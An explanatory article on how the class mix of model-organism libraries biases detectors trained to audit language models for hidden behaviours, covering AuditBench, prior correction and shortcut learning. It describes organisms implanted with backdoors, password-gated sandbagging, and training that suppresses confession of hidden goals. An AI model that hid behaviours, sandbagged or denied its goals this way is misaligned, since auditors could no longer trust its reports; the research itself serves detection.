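# How the class mix of model organisms biases detectors trained on them

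## Model organisms, trained detectors and the class mix

In AI safety research, a model organism is a language model that researchers have trained to have a known behaviour, often an unwanted one, so they can study the behaviour or test auditing methods on the model. Auditors look for behaviours that a model's developers did not intend or did not disclose. To train tools for this work, research groups now build hundreds of model organisms and label each with the behaviour they put into it. A library is a labelled set of model organisms. A detector is a tool that learns from a library to judge whether a model has a hidden behaviour, or which one it has.

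The class mix of a library of model organisms is the proportion of its behaviours that are harmful or harmless, and the proportion that appear only under special conditions or nearly all the time. A detector trained on the library learns from these proportions as well as from the organisms, and they can bias how it classifies models from outside the library.

### From lab mice to language models

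The term "model organism" comes from biology, where it means a species, such as the lab mouse, that scientists study in place of others. It had long been in use when the US National Institutes of Health formally recognized it in 2000, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Organisms* (2026). A 2023 research agenda from Anthropic, *Model Organisms of Misalignment*, brought it into AI safety. The agenda starts from a shortage of evidence. A model that deceives well will also evade the tools meant to expose it, so researchers can't collect confirmed, naturally occurring cases and learn from them. If they instead train a model to deceive, they know the deception is there and can tell when a tool misses it.

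The term "model organism" is a loose metaphor. The 2026 post *on model organisms 1*, by a researcher at Arcadia Impact, argues that many of these models are closer to what biologists call disease models, such as strains of mouse that reliably develop kidney disease or Alzheimer's. The mouse's illness may only resemble the human one, and likewise, what a detector learns from implanted behaviours may not hold for behaviours that arise by accident in ordinary training. In *Three types of model organism*, Francis Rhys Ward recommends building several organisms of the same failure by independent methods, because a result that appears in all of them is more likely to hold for a real system.

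Detectors need many model organisms because they learn from labelled examples, and often only the person who trained a model knows the correct label. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) describes two organisms that deny having the same hidden goal in the same words, where the denial is true for one and a lie for the other. Nobody could label the two transcripts correctly without knowing how each model was trained.

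### How a detector learns from a library

The builder fine-tunes many copies of one base model, each on data that shows a single behaviour. Fine-tuning usually adds a LoRA adapter, a small set of weights that alters the model's behaviour while the original weights stay fixed. The builder stores each copy in a library with a description of its behaviour. *WaXup* (Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé, 2026) represents such a library as a set of triples (θ, x, y), where θ is a fine-tuned model, x is a question about its training, and y is the right answer. Training adjusts the detector, τ, to minimise its average error on y over all the triples. The builder then tests the detector on organisms held back from training.

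The class mix affects the detector through that average. If a library has a hundred organisms of one class and ten of another, and training draws on all of them equally, the first class gets ten times the weight of the second, regardless of how common each is among the models auditors will later examine.

Detectors differ in their inputs and outputs. One kind, the self-report adapter, is a LoRA adapter trained across a library of model organisms to make each one describe its implanted behaviour when asked. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (Goel et al., 2025) introduced the approach, and *Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang et al., 2026) extended it to a much more varied library.

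In the second kind, a separate language model reads the audited model's weights, or a summary of them, and answers questions about them. *Weight Oracles* (Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) does this for toy networks of about 2,000 parameters, and *LoRAcles* applies the idea to LoRA adapters for models with 14 billion and 70 billion parameters. *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026) tests a version in which the reading model gets only a one-page summary of the weight change.

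Clean-versus-poisoned classifiers predict whether someone has hidden a backdoor in a model, meaning a rule that makes it misbehave when a chosen trigger appears. TrojAI, a programme of the US intelligence research agency IARPA, focused on this kind of detection. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes two main strategies: looking for statistical anomalies in the weights, and working backwards from the model to find a trigger that activates the backdoor.

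Probes are small classifiers that take a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing a text, as input. The simplest, a linear probe, is a logistic regression (a weighted sum turned into a probability) on the activations at one layer and one token. A probe normally scores one passage of text at a time, so its training set consists more of labelled transcripts than of labelled models. The class mix matters there too. Hollinsworth and colleagues split their 163,016 transcripts equally between falsehoods and honest statements.

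### The two axes of the class mix

One axis separates harmful organisms, whose implanted behaviour would concern an auditor, from benign ones, whose implanted behaviour is harmless or even helpful. The other separates conditional behaviours, which a model shows only when some trigger, topic or situation is present, from unconditional ones, which it shows across most prompts. Three of the examples below come from the library of Shenoy and colleagues, and the Star Wars fan comes from a benchmark that Boëlle and colleagues reused.

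| | Harmful | Benign |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional | Adds spelling mistakes when a user asks it to fix spelling | Answers as a Star Wars fan, but only if the prompt begins with a set trigger phrase |
| Unconditional | Tries to build unhealthy emotional ties with users | Brings up tidal pools whatever the subject |

Both axes are less clear-cut than the table suggests. Backdoors are not always harmful, since many of the organisms that Shenoy and colleagues classify as backdoors attach a trigger to a quirk no worse than the tidal pools. Rare behaviours are not always conditional either. The same library has 100 organisms whose training data showed a quirk in only 6 to 15% of responses, without tying it to a condition.

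A benign organism also differs from a clean model, because it has an implanted behaviour that a detector should name. A clean model has no implanted behaviour, either because it has not been modified or because it was fine-tuned only on ordinary data, so the correct answer is that there is nothing to report. Shenoy and colleagues list 682 organisms in eight behaviour categories. One category contains 100 benign roleplays, such as a safety-focused medical expert, but there is no category of clean models, so every correct description in the library names some behaviour. The builders did mix behaviour-free responses into the training data of many organisms, but this does not make those organisms clean models. The responses teach an organism when to act normally, and it still shows its implanted behaviour the rest of the time.

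### AuditBench, the common test set

Much of the evidence on self-report adapters and weight readers comes from one benchmark, *AuditBench*. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built it because earlier work offered only a handful of model organisms, too few for general conclusions about auditing tools. It contains 56 models made from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, each with one of 14 behaviours that the builders regard as concerning. One model subtly favours Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions, another invents citations when a user asks for sources on AI safety, and a third defers to users who are wrong.

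The builders implanted each behaviour in two ways. In transcript distillation, the model trains on 3,000 conversations in which an assistant displays the behaviour, along with 3,000 ordinary ones. In synthetic document fine-tuning, it trains on 40,000 invented documents about a fictional AI system, "PRISM-4 from Nexus Research". These describe evaluations in which PRISM-4 showed the behaviour, but contain no demonstrations of it. The model then shows the behaviour when told that it is PRISM-4.

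Many of these models confessed to their implanted behaviour when asked. Sheshadri and colleagues report confessions on about 9% of test prompts for the transcript models and about 51% for the document models, so they added a second round of training to discourage confession, in two versions. An automated attacker first elicited confessions from a model, and another model rewrote those replies to remove the confession. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the organism to imitate the rewritten replies. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) does the same and penalises the original confessions. After KTO, the rates fell to about 1% for the transcript models and 2% for the document models. There are 56 models in total, covering 14 behaviours, two ways of implanting them and two ways of training against confession.

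Some of the 14 behaviours, such as flattery and self-promotion, appear in a large share of responses. Others appear only in particular contexts. The Contextual Optimism model, for example, gives only positive feedback to people who say they are Anthropic researchers and treats everyone else normally. This difference matters a lot when auditing by conversation. Sheshadri and colleagues gave an AI investigator ordinary chat access to the models and ten guesses. It found the animal-welfare behaviour in 60 of 64 runs, but it found scepticism of AI regulation in only 1 of 16 runs on the document model trained with SFT not to confess it.

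All 56 models in AuditBench carry a behaviour that its builders count as concerning, and none is clean. A tendency to report harm therefore does little to lower a detector's score, while a detector trained to expect harmless quirks may look worse than it would on a more mixed set. High scores on AuditBench are good evidence that a tool can find implanted misbehaviour, but very little evidence of what it would report about a clean model.

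### Ways for a detector to be wrong

A detector's true-positive rate is how often it flags models that have a hidden behaviour, and its false-positive rate is how often it flags models that don't. Both rates are needed to judge a detector, because one that flags every model scores 100% on both. Kabra and colleagues tested their weight reader on 50 backdoored toy networks and 50 clean ones. On the standard type of backdoor, it reached a true-positive rate of 94% at a false-positive rate of 20%, so it caught 47 backdoored networks and wrongly flagged 10 clean ones. Papers on self-report adapters often report only a verbalization rate, the share of a model's self-reports that correctly name its implanted behaviour. Shenoy and colleagues caution that this rate measures only true positives.

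A detector's prior is the probability it assigns to a class before it considers evidence from the model being examined. A trained detector learns its prior from the mix of classes in its training library. If nine in ten organisms in the library are harmful, a detector that always answers "harmful" will be right nine times in ten during training. Strong evidence can override this prior, but when a behaviour leaves only faint traces, as may well happen in the cases auditors care about most, the prior can determine the answer.

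A detector can become unreliable when the models under audit differ from the library it was trained on. Under label shift, the class shares change but the models within each class look the same. For example, half the library might have backdoors, compared with one in a thousand of the models that customers upload, while backdoored models look alike in both places. Under covariate shift, the inputs change but the relation between input and label does not. Boëlle and colleagues describe covariate shift for detectors whose inputs are models. Someone may have implanted the same behaviour with a different learning rate, a larger adapter or another training objective, so that the weights look unfamiliar although the correct description has not changed. An auditor who moves from a library to real models should probably expect both shifts at once.

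A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not the thing to be detected. Reese and colleagues give the example of image classifiers that learn to associate cows with grassy backgrounds. Kabra and colleagues found a similar shortcut in a language model that was meant to predict the output of one block of a small network from the block's weights. The block adds its input to its result, and the model had learned to use the input alone and ignore the weights. Its accuracy stopped improving at 45%, and a classifier that uses only the input gets 45.1%. Probes can learn shortcuts too. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) notes that earlier deception probes relied on spurious correlations and flagged honest responses.

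Detectors can also learn shortcuts from the traces that an organism's training recipe leaves. In *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried*, Arcadia Alignment sampled 18,584 completions from AuditBench organisms trained on synthetic documents about a fictional AI system, PRISM-4. The prompts didn't tell the models that they were PRISM-4, but 15.2% of the completions mentioned it or its fictional maker. The organisms tested were the smaller, Qwen-based ones, and AuditBench's main results use Llama, so the figure may not carry over. Still, a detector trained on organisms like these could do well by recognising traces of the documents, and it would then have little evidence to use on a model that acquired the same behaviour another way. Memorisation is a related danger. Boëlle and colleagues' standard self-report adapter had almost memorised its training library within 300 steps, and its performance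 on AuditBench peaked early and then fell slightly.

An auditor can't see the effect of the class mix from the outside. If a self-report adapter makes a model state that it downplays fire risks, the statement may be true, or the adapter may have learned to produce such statements because many organisms in its library were labelled with dangerous advice. Asking again does not necessarily help, because repetition tends to average out scattered errors but makes a consistent error look like a finding. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (Kutsyk and Zieliński, 2026) tested introspection adapters, the self-report adapters of Shenoy and colleagues, on seven implanted behaviours. The adapters missed some of the behaviours entirely and consistently reported wrong ones in their place. An auditor therefore has to ask whether a trained detector is reporting what is in the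 model or what was common in its library.

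## What theory predicts when class shares change

A library's class mix can bias a detector in two ways. It sets the detector's prior, and it can create a shortcut if some other feature of the organisms correlates with their class. A long-established formula corrects the effect on the prior, but no such formula corrects a shortcut, because the detector has learned the wrong features. The two faults can look alike in an audit, but they affect how a detector ranks models differently.

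### How the class mix becomes a prior

Take a detector that reads some evidence x about a model, such as its weights or its answers, and gives the probability that the model is harmful rather than benign. Suppose a share π of the library is harmful. For an organism from that library, Bayes' rule gives

P(harmful | x) = π p(x | harmful) / [π p(x | harmful) + (1 − π) p(x | benign)]

where p(x | harmful) is how often harmful organisms produce the evidence x, and p(x | benign) is how often benign ones do. Dividing by the matching expression for P(benign | x) cancels the denominator, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

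log [P(harmful | x) / P(benign | x)] = log [p(x | harmful) / p(x | benign)] + log [π / (1 − π)]

The first term on the right is the log of the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more often harmful organisms produce this evidence than benign ones do. This term depends on the model under audit, while the last term depends only on the library.

A detector comes to follow this formula through training, because its average error over the library is lowest when its outputs equal these probabilities. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002) point out in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* that this holds for squared error and for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, as long as training reaches the minimum. The Kullback-Leibler divergence has the same minimum as the cross-entropy loss that most networks use.

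Suppose a model shows a trace that is four times as common among harmful organisms as among benign ones. If half the library is harmful, the prior odds of harm are 1 to 1, the final odds are 4 to 1, and the detector outputs 0.80. If only a fifth of the library is harmful, the prior odds are 1 to 4, the final odds are 1 to 1, and the detector outputs 0.50 for the same model and trace.

| Likelihood ratio | Half harmful | A fifth harmful | 2% harmful |
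|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no evidence) | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.075 |
| 20 | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.29 |
| 400 | 0.998 | 0.99 | 0.89 |

The class mix hardly affects the verdict when the likelihood ratio is 400, but it determines the verdict when the ratio is 4. The four models are still in the same order in every column, which is useful for diagnosis.

### Correcting for a known share

If the auditor knows how common harmful models are in the population under audit, there is no need to retrain. Saerens and colleagues give the correction for any number of classes. Multiply the detector's probability for each class by the ratio of that class's share in the new population to its share in the library, then rescale so that the results add up to one:

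P_new(i | x) = r_i P_lib(i | x) / Σ_j r_j P_lib(j | x), where r_i = P_new(i) / P_lib(i)

Suppose 2% of the audited population is harmful. The detector from the evenly split library gave probabilities of 0.80 for harmful and 0.20 for benign. The ratios are 0.02/0.50 = 0.04 and 0.98/0.50 = 1.96, so the products are 0.032 and 0.392, and the corrected probability of harmful is 0.032/0.424, or about 0.075. The detector from the library that was one-fifth harmful gave 0.50, which also corrects to about 0.075.

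Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, proved the two-class version and showed how to use it in decisions. If correct verdicts carry no loss, an auditor should investigate whenever the probability exceeds the loss from a false alarm divided by the combined loss from a false alarm and a miss. For an auditor who thinks a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, that threshold is 1/21, or about 0.048, so this model, at 0.075, should be investigated.

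In Elkan's results, changing the library's class mix is also equivalent to changing the detector's threshold. In theory, quadrupling the benign organisms and keeping the threshold at 0.5 has the same effect as leaving the library alone and raising the threshold to 0.8. Elkan therefore advised training on the data as given and adjusting the decision afterwards. That advice concerned simple Bayesian classifiers and decision trees, and it applies less directly to large networks.

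Saerens and colleagues tested the correction on a small neural network trained on 1,000 artificial cases, split equally between two classes. They then applied the network to test sets with other splits. When one class made up 10% of the cases, the uncorrected network was right 90.1% of the time, about as often as if it had always chosen the more common class. Correcting with the true class shares raised this to 94.0%.

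The correction requires each class to look the same inside and outside the library. Saerens and colleagues note that this assumption is natural if researchers choose their training examples by class label alone. Library builders instead choose training recipes and behaviour categories, and the harmful models an auditor meets may come from quite different recipes and categories.

The library must also contain every class that the auditor may meet. If it has no clean models, the prior for "clean" is zero, so the posterior is zero whatever the evidence. The correction can't help, since it would have to divide by zero. The library of Shenoy and colleagues has no clean models. In theory, a detector trained only on such a library has no basis for answering that a model is clean.

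### Estimating an unknown share

Auditors rarely know how common harmful models are, but they can sometimes estimate it without labelling any of the models they audit. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) introduces the problem with the example of a hospital that trains a pneumonia detector when 0.1% of patients have the disease. Some months later, the detector flags 5% of patients. Because it learned its prior when the disease was rare, it probably misses doubtful cases, so the true rate may be above 5%.

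Their estimator uses the detector's known error rates to work back from the share it flags. For two classes, if h is the harmful share of the population,

share flagged = (true-positive rate × h) + (false-positive rate × (1 − h))

Suppose the detector has a true-positive rate of 0.8 and a false-positive rate of 0.1 on held-out organisms, and it flags 17% of the audited models. If h is the fraction of audited models that are harmful, then 0.17 = 0.8h + 0.1(1 − h), so h is 10%. With more classes, the same reasoning gives a set of linear equations. This works even if the detector is biased or inaccurate, as long as its outputs differ enough between classes for the equations to have a single solution. With two classes, the true-positive and false-positive rates only need to differ.

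The estimate needs a population of models. With only one model, the share flagged is either 0 or 1, so the equation gives a harmful share of −14% or 129%. Questioning that model a thousand times doesn't help, because its answers don't show how common harmful models are elsewhere. An auditor with one model has to take the prior from another source and defend it.

The estimate can be rough even when many models are audited. In the example above, its standard error would be about 5 percentage points with 100 models and about 1.7 with 1,000, assuming the auditor knows the detector's error rates exactly. Measuring those rates on labelled cases adds error, which has a separate term in the bound that Lipton and colleagues prove. With organism libraries, this error is likely to be the bigger problem. Kabra and colleagues measured their weight reader's 20% false-positive rate on 50 clean networks.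 The sampling error in that rate alone would add about 7.6 points of uncertainty to an estimated share of backdoored networks, too much to tell a population with 1% from one with 5%.

Saerens and colleagues had proposed another estimator, a form of the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm. It starts from the library's shares, corrects every output, averages the corrected outputs to get new shares, and repeats until the shares settle. When the true share in their test was 10%, it estimated 14.7%, while the method based on error rates estimated 18.1%. Both estimates were too high but much closer to the true share than the 50% the network had learned.

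Recent estimators address particular weaknesses of these two. The estimator in *Graph–Smoothed Bayesian Black-Box Shift Estimator and Its Information Geometry* (Kimura, 2025) treats both the detector's error rates and the class shares as uncertain, and returns a range of plausible shares instead of a single number. It also links similar classes, so that the estimate for a class with few examples can draw on data from classes like it. This might suit a library with many small behaviour categories, although someone would have to decide which categories are alike. A poor choice biases the estimate, but Kimura proves that this bias shrinks as the data grow.

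*Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (Zhang, Batista and Kanhere, 2026) presents a method that estimates class shares by first counting the predicted classes of the cases a classifier is most confident about. It then works through the less confident cases, using the running count to correct each prediction before adding it to the count. The method needs only the top class to be right after the correction, while EM needs accurate probabilities for every class. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, the method's squared error under severe shifts was about a third lower than EM's when the probabilities were recalibrated in one common way. Without recalibration, a method based on error rates beat both.

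When Zhang and colleagues used the estimated shares to correct the classifier itself, accuracy rose slightly under the most severe shifts, but the true-positive rate averaged over classes fell by a significant margin. The corrected classifier wrongly assigned fewer examples to rare classes but missed more of their real members. In many audits the harmful models would be the rare class, so an auditor who corrects the prior but keeps the cutoff at 0.5 could easily miss most of them. Elkan's cost-based threshold therefore matters as much as the correction.

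### Detectors that write descriptions

Self-report adapters and many weight readers produce a sentence instead of a probability. The argument from Bayes' rule still applies, with each possible description treated as a class:

P(description | x) ∝ p(x | description) × share of the library with that description

If the evidence fits every description about equally well, the first factor is about the same for all of them and cancels out. The detector then effectively draws a description at random from its training library. A detector trained equally on all 682 organisms of Shenoy and colleagues would describe a benign roleplay about 15% of the time, since 100 of them are benign roleplays. Its answer would be fluent and specific but carry no information about the audited model. The bias can be larger if the detector always gives its most likely answer instead of sampling. With a 60/40 split between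 two descriptions, it would give the first one every time.

Neural networks do behave roughly like this in other settings. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) tested networks on inputs increasingly unlike their training data. The outputs tended to drift towards the constant answer that would give the lowest training loss if the network couldn't see the input. For a classifier with cross-entropy loss, that answer is the class shares of the training set. The pattern appeared across eight image and text datasets, with exceptions such as inputs designed to fool the network. Their explanation is that unfamiliar inputs produce weaker internal signals, so the output depends mostly on the network's constant terms, which training has set close to the best constant answer.

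In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions with answers A to D. They spread the answers evenly over all four letters for questions on material familiar to the model, and evenly over B and C for questions on unfamiliar material. Afterwards, the model favoured the correct letter on familiar test questions, but its answers approached an even split between B and C as questions became less familiar.

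In another experiment, they labelled the unfamiliar training questions "I don't know", and the model learned to give that answer to unfamiliar test questions. When they instead spread the same number of these labels across familiar and unfamiliar questions, how often the model answered "I don't know" no longer depended on the question's familiarity.

For organism libraries, this suggests that the overall class mix may matter less than the mix among organisms whose behaviour the detector can't identify. Suppose the benign half of a library has obvious quirks, such as bringing up tidal pools, and the harmful half has subtle sabotage. The detector would learn to identify the quirks but would have to guess at the sabotage, and its guesses would be descriptions of harm. It would then tend to report harm when it can't identify a model's behaviour, even though the library was evenly balanced. Both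 papers tested unfamiliar inputs, not unfamiliar models, so applying their results to auditing is an inference. That inference seems reasonable for weight readers, which are themselves fine-tuned language models, but less certain for self-report adapters, which change the model they describe.

### When the category gives away the class

A detector can learn a shortcut even when the two classes are the same size. The libraries below each have 100 harmful and 100 benign organisms, so detectors trained on them learn the same prior.

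| Behaviour category | Separated library | Crossed library |
|---|---|---|
| Triggered behaviours | 100 harmful, 0 benign | 50 harmful, 50 benign |
| Roleplays | 0 harmful, 100 benign | 50 harmful, 50 benign |

In the separated library, a detector can get every label right by recognising whether an organism has a trigger. It never needs to learn what the behaviour does. To put this formally, split the evidence into c, the behaviour category, and v, the content of the behaviour:

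log odds of harmful = log [p(v | harmful, c) / p(v | benign, c)] + log [P(harmful | c) / P(benign | c)]

The last term acts as a separate prior for each category. In the crossed library it is zero, so the detector can reduce its error only by learning about content. In the separated library it is infinite, so content can't reduce the error further once the detector can identify the category. Libraries in between have the same problem to a lesser degree. If 90 of 100 triggered organisms are harmful, the trigger alone gives nine-to-one odds of harm, and the content must favour "benign" by more than nine to one for the detector to classify an organism as benign.

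A detector trained on the separated library might still learn about content, which predicts the labels as well as traces of the training recipe do. The training loss doesn't favour either, so the outcome depends on which features are easier for the network to extract. Those may well be the recipe traces, such as the stray mentions of PRISM-4 by some AuditBench organisms.

Suppose the detector has learned only the category, and an auditor runs it on 1,000 models. Of these, 300 have triggers and 700 are roleplays, and 10% of each group is harmful. The detector flags all 300 triggered models. It catches 30 of the 100 harmful models and wrongly flags 270 of the 900 benign ones, so its true-positive and false-positive rates are both 30%, and its verdict gives no information about whether a model is harmful. On held-out organisms from its own library, the same detector had a true-positive rate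 of 100% and a false-positive rate of 0%.

Prior correction can't fix this because it multiplies every model's odds by the same factor, which doesn't change their order. The detector would still give a harmless triggered model higher odds than a harmful roleplaying one. The estimate of the harmful share is also wrong. When 30% of models are flagged, the equation, using the library's error rates, estimates that 30% are harmful, but the true share is 10%. The harmful models in this population look different from the harmful organisms in the library, while both methods assume they look the same.

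Correction can also work within classes when only the shares of known subclasses have changed. Suppose a detector catches 95% of backdoors and 35% of flatterers. If the harmful organisms in the library are half backdoors and half flatterers, its true-positive rate is 65%. That rate falls to 41% in the field if nine in ten harmful models there are flatterers and the rest are backdoors. *Class and subclass probability re-estimation to adapt a classifier* proposes an algorithm that treats each class as a mixture of subclasses, assumes that only the subclass shares change, and uses unlabelled cases to adjust the classifier's outputs. Adjusting shares still cannot supply a combination that the library lacks, such as a harmful roleplay in the separated library.

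### Ranking or threshold

A changed prior adds the same constant to every model's log odds, so the scores shift together and the models stay in the same order, as in each column of the first table. A shortcut changes the order, so a tester can distinguish the two by checking how well the detector ranks models, separately from where its threshold is set.

The usual measure of ranking is the area under the ROC curve, or AUC. It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful model gets a higher score than a randomly chosen benign one, with ties counting as half. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. The detector in the example above, which scores models only by whether they have a trigger, has an AUC of exactly 0.5 on the 1,000 audited models.

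To run the test, a builder trains two detectors on libraries with different class mixes and scores the same set of models with both. If the AUC is the same and only the number of flagged models differs, the class mix has changed the prior, and a new cutoff will fix it. If one detector has a lower AUC, no cutoff will make it as good as the other. When both problems are present, the builder can choose the best cutoff for each detector, and any remaining gap is not due to the prior.

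The shared test set must contain both harmful and benign models in each behaviour category. If it has the same gaps as a separated library, a detector that relies on the shortcut will rank its models perfectly. AuditBench is unsuitable because it has no benign models to rank the harmful ones against. If adding benign organisms to a library lowers a detector's verbalization rate on AuditBench, the cause could be a shifted prior or worse features, and AuditBench alone isn't enough to determine which.

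A lower AUC can also result from a lack of data rather than a shortcut. If a builder keeps the library's size fixed and raises the harmful share from 50% to 95%, few benign organisms remain, and the detector may have too little data to learn what they look like. Scoring each category separately helps distinguish the two causes. A detector that ranks models well across the whole test set but poorly within each category is probably relying on the category.

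Detectors that write descriptions don't produce a score, so they need an extra step before they can rank models. One option is to rank models by the difference between the probabilities that the detector assigns to a fixed harmful description and a fixed benign one.

### The limits of reweighting

A builder who can't make more benign organisms might instead weight each one more heavily in the training loss. If a tenth of the library is benign, giving each benign organism nine times the weight should, in theory, have the same effect as balancing the library, but in large networks the extra weight often has no lasting effect.

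Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained image networks on 5,000 photographs of cats and 5,000 of dogs, with class weights ranging from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the weights changed how many test images the networks assigned to each class. After 1,000 passes through the data, most of the weighted networks were indistinguishable from unweighted ones. But when they removed some photographs of one class, the network assigned more images to the larger class, including pictures of other things and random noise. Weighting the loss against the imbalance, the standard remedy, did not correct this.

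Large networks can classify all their training examples correctly. Once they do, training with cross-entropy lowers the loss mainly by making the outputs more extreme. In a linear classifier, the boundary between the classes gradually settles as far as possible from the nearest examples on either side. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021) note in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* that giving an example a weight of nine is the same as including nine copies of it. The copies all lie in the same place, so they don't change where the boundary settles. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) developed the theory behind Byrd and Lipton's observation in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*.

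Researchers have since looked for ways to make importance weights affect the trained model. Byrd and Lipton found that L2 regularisation, a penalty on large network weights, restored some of their effect. The replication *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) again found that importance weighting made no difference on imbalanced image data, even with L2 regularisation. Wang and colleagues attribute the lack of effect to the shape of the loss. Cross-entropy falls off exponentially as an example moves away from the boundary. With a loss that falls off more slowly, importance weights kept their influence, and test accuracy improved by as much as 9% over weighted cross-entropy. One of their two datasets contained a spurious correlation, so their experiment on it is the closest of these to the problem of shortcuts.

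How long a detector trains also matters. In *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) trained a small network on four classes of handwritten digits, two with 100 examples each and two with 10. Without re-weighting, the network separated the two large classes by step 40, separated large from small by step 150, and could tell the two small classes apart only at step 183. With re-weighting, it improved on all four classes together and had learned them by about step 70. In their simplified mathematical model, training reaches the same end point with or without re-weighting, and only the order of learning changes. If harmful organisms outnumber benign ones ten to one, a detector whose training stops early may tell harmful behaviours apart while still confusing the benign ones.

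Builders who start from a pretrained language model may often stop training their detectors within this early period. Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, to recognise paraphrases. People normally fine-tune BERT for three or four passes through the data, but with the more extreme weights, its predictions took more than 100 passes to settle. Reweighting could therefore affect a detector after a short training run, though the size of the effect would depend on when the builder stopped.

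Linear probes differ because they have far fewer parameters and often can't separate the classes in their training data. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, studied networks in which only the final linear layer is retrained, which is mathematically close to training a probe. They found that weighting works there, but the weight must be larger than the usual ratio of class sizes. For a probe with 1,000 activation values as inputs, trained on 5,000 transcripts of which a fifth are harmful, the usual weight for a harmful transcript is 4, while their formula gives 7. With only 2,000 transcripts, no finite weight would give the two classes equal error rates. Discarding benign transcripts until the classes are the same size would equalise the error rates, but both would be higher than with the right weight. The formula assumes bell-shaped data and squared error,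 so the exact numbers won't apply to real activations, although the researchers saw the same trend in image classifiers.

Reweighting can't remove the shortcut in a fully separated library under any of these conditions. The library has no benign triggered organisms or harmful roleplays to give more weight to, so the builder has to make them.

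## Experiments that changed the composition of an organism library

Few researchers have changed the contents of an organism library and measured the effect on a detector. Shenoy and colleagues ran the fullest set of such experiments, training introspection adapters on many subsets of their library. In the most striking one, adapters correctly named the hidden behaviours of AuditBench models in 40.5% of answers when the library had no benign roleplays, and in 25.6% when it included them. Theory predicts such a fall, but the 40.5% comes from a single adapter, and the paper's best adapters don't show the same pattern.

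### Training an introspection adapter

Shenoy and colleagues usually used Llama 3.3 70B Instruct as the base model. For most behaviours, they described the behaviour in a system prompt (instructions that come before the conversation), collected a model's replies, and had another model discard any that didn't show it. They fine-tuned the organism on the remaining replies and labelled it with a short first-person description, such as "I downplay fire risks to cause harm".

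| Behaviour category | Organisms | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quirks | 100 | Brings up tidal pools in any context |
| Rare quirks | 100 | Occasionally adds a made-up time of day |
| Backdoors | 100 | Introduces errors only when fixing spelling |
| Heuristic following | 98 | Always chooses the cheapest home |
| Harmful roleplay | 100 | Downplays fire risks |
| Benign roleplay | 100 | Acts as a safety-focused medical expert |
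| Obscured malign | 56 | Builds unhealthy dependence, with harmless quirks as distractors |
| Sandbaggers | 28 | Answers maths questions correctly only when given a password |

The supervised stage trains one adapter, A, across all the organisms. At each step, the training program draws several organisms and several questions for each, attaches A to each organism, and adjusts A to make the right answers more likely. The quantity it minimises is

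L(A) = −E[log p(y | x; M + Δᵢ + A)]

where M is the base model, Δᵢ is the set of weights that gives organism i its behaviour, x is a question and y is the right answer. E is the average over the library. M and Δᵢ stay fixed.

Because the same A is attached to every organism, any tendency it has towards one kind of description affects every model an auditor attaches it to. Even a very small adapter, a single fixed vector added at one layer of the smaller Qwen3-14B, raised the rate of correct reports to about 2.4 times the rate without an adapter. Shenoy and colleagues conclude that the models already represent their behaviours internally and that the adapter mainly gets them to report what is there. A fixed vector can't carry information about any particular organism, but it can make some kinds of answer more likely for all of them.

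After supervised training, the adapter still causes many hallucinated reports, in which a model describes a behaviour it doesn't have. Shenoy and colleagues therefore added a second stage, direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of answers and makes the better one more likely relative to the worse. They held back 10% of the behaviours from the supervised stage, collected the adapter's reports on organisms with those behaviours, and had a language model score each report for accuracy from 1 to 10. In each pair, the preferred answer had to score at least 7 and beat the other by at least 2 points. Some pairs contrasted the true description with descriptions of unrelated behaviours.

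The scoring guide gives a vague statement such as "I try to be helpful" only 3 or 4 points, so a vague answer can never be the preferred one. DPO therefore trains the adapter to choose the right behaviour over a wrong one, but in none of the training examples is the right answer that there is nothing to report.

On AuditBench, an AI investigator with an introspection adapter as a tool found the hidden behaviour in 59% of runs. The rate was 53% with the next-best tool and 44% with the best earlier tool that used the model's internals. The adapter had gone through both stages of training, on a library of six categories. Shenoy and colleagues had left out the sandbaggers and the obscured malign organisms but kept the benign roleplays.

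### Leaving out one category at a time

Shenoy and colleagues trained Llama 70B adapters on every combination of seven of the library's eight categories, using only supervised training, and measured each adapter's verbalization rate on AuditBench. Including benign roleplay lowered the average rate from 40.5% to 25.6%. They hypothesize that so many organisms with the same kind of helpful behaviour condition the adapter "against predicting a harmful behavior". For future work, they suggest either using many more categories with fewer organisms in each or ensuring that no category is entirely harmful or entirely benign.

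Of the eight adapters trained with one category left out, only one left out benign roleplay. The 40.5% is that adapter's score, and the 25.6% is the average of the other seven. Shenoy and colleagues warn that normal variation between single training runs accounts for a significant part of the differences. They ran each combination once, so the experiment can't show how large that variation is. If the standard deviation between repeat runs were 7 points or more, the 15-point gap would be within two standard errors.

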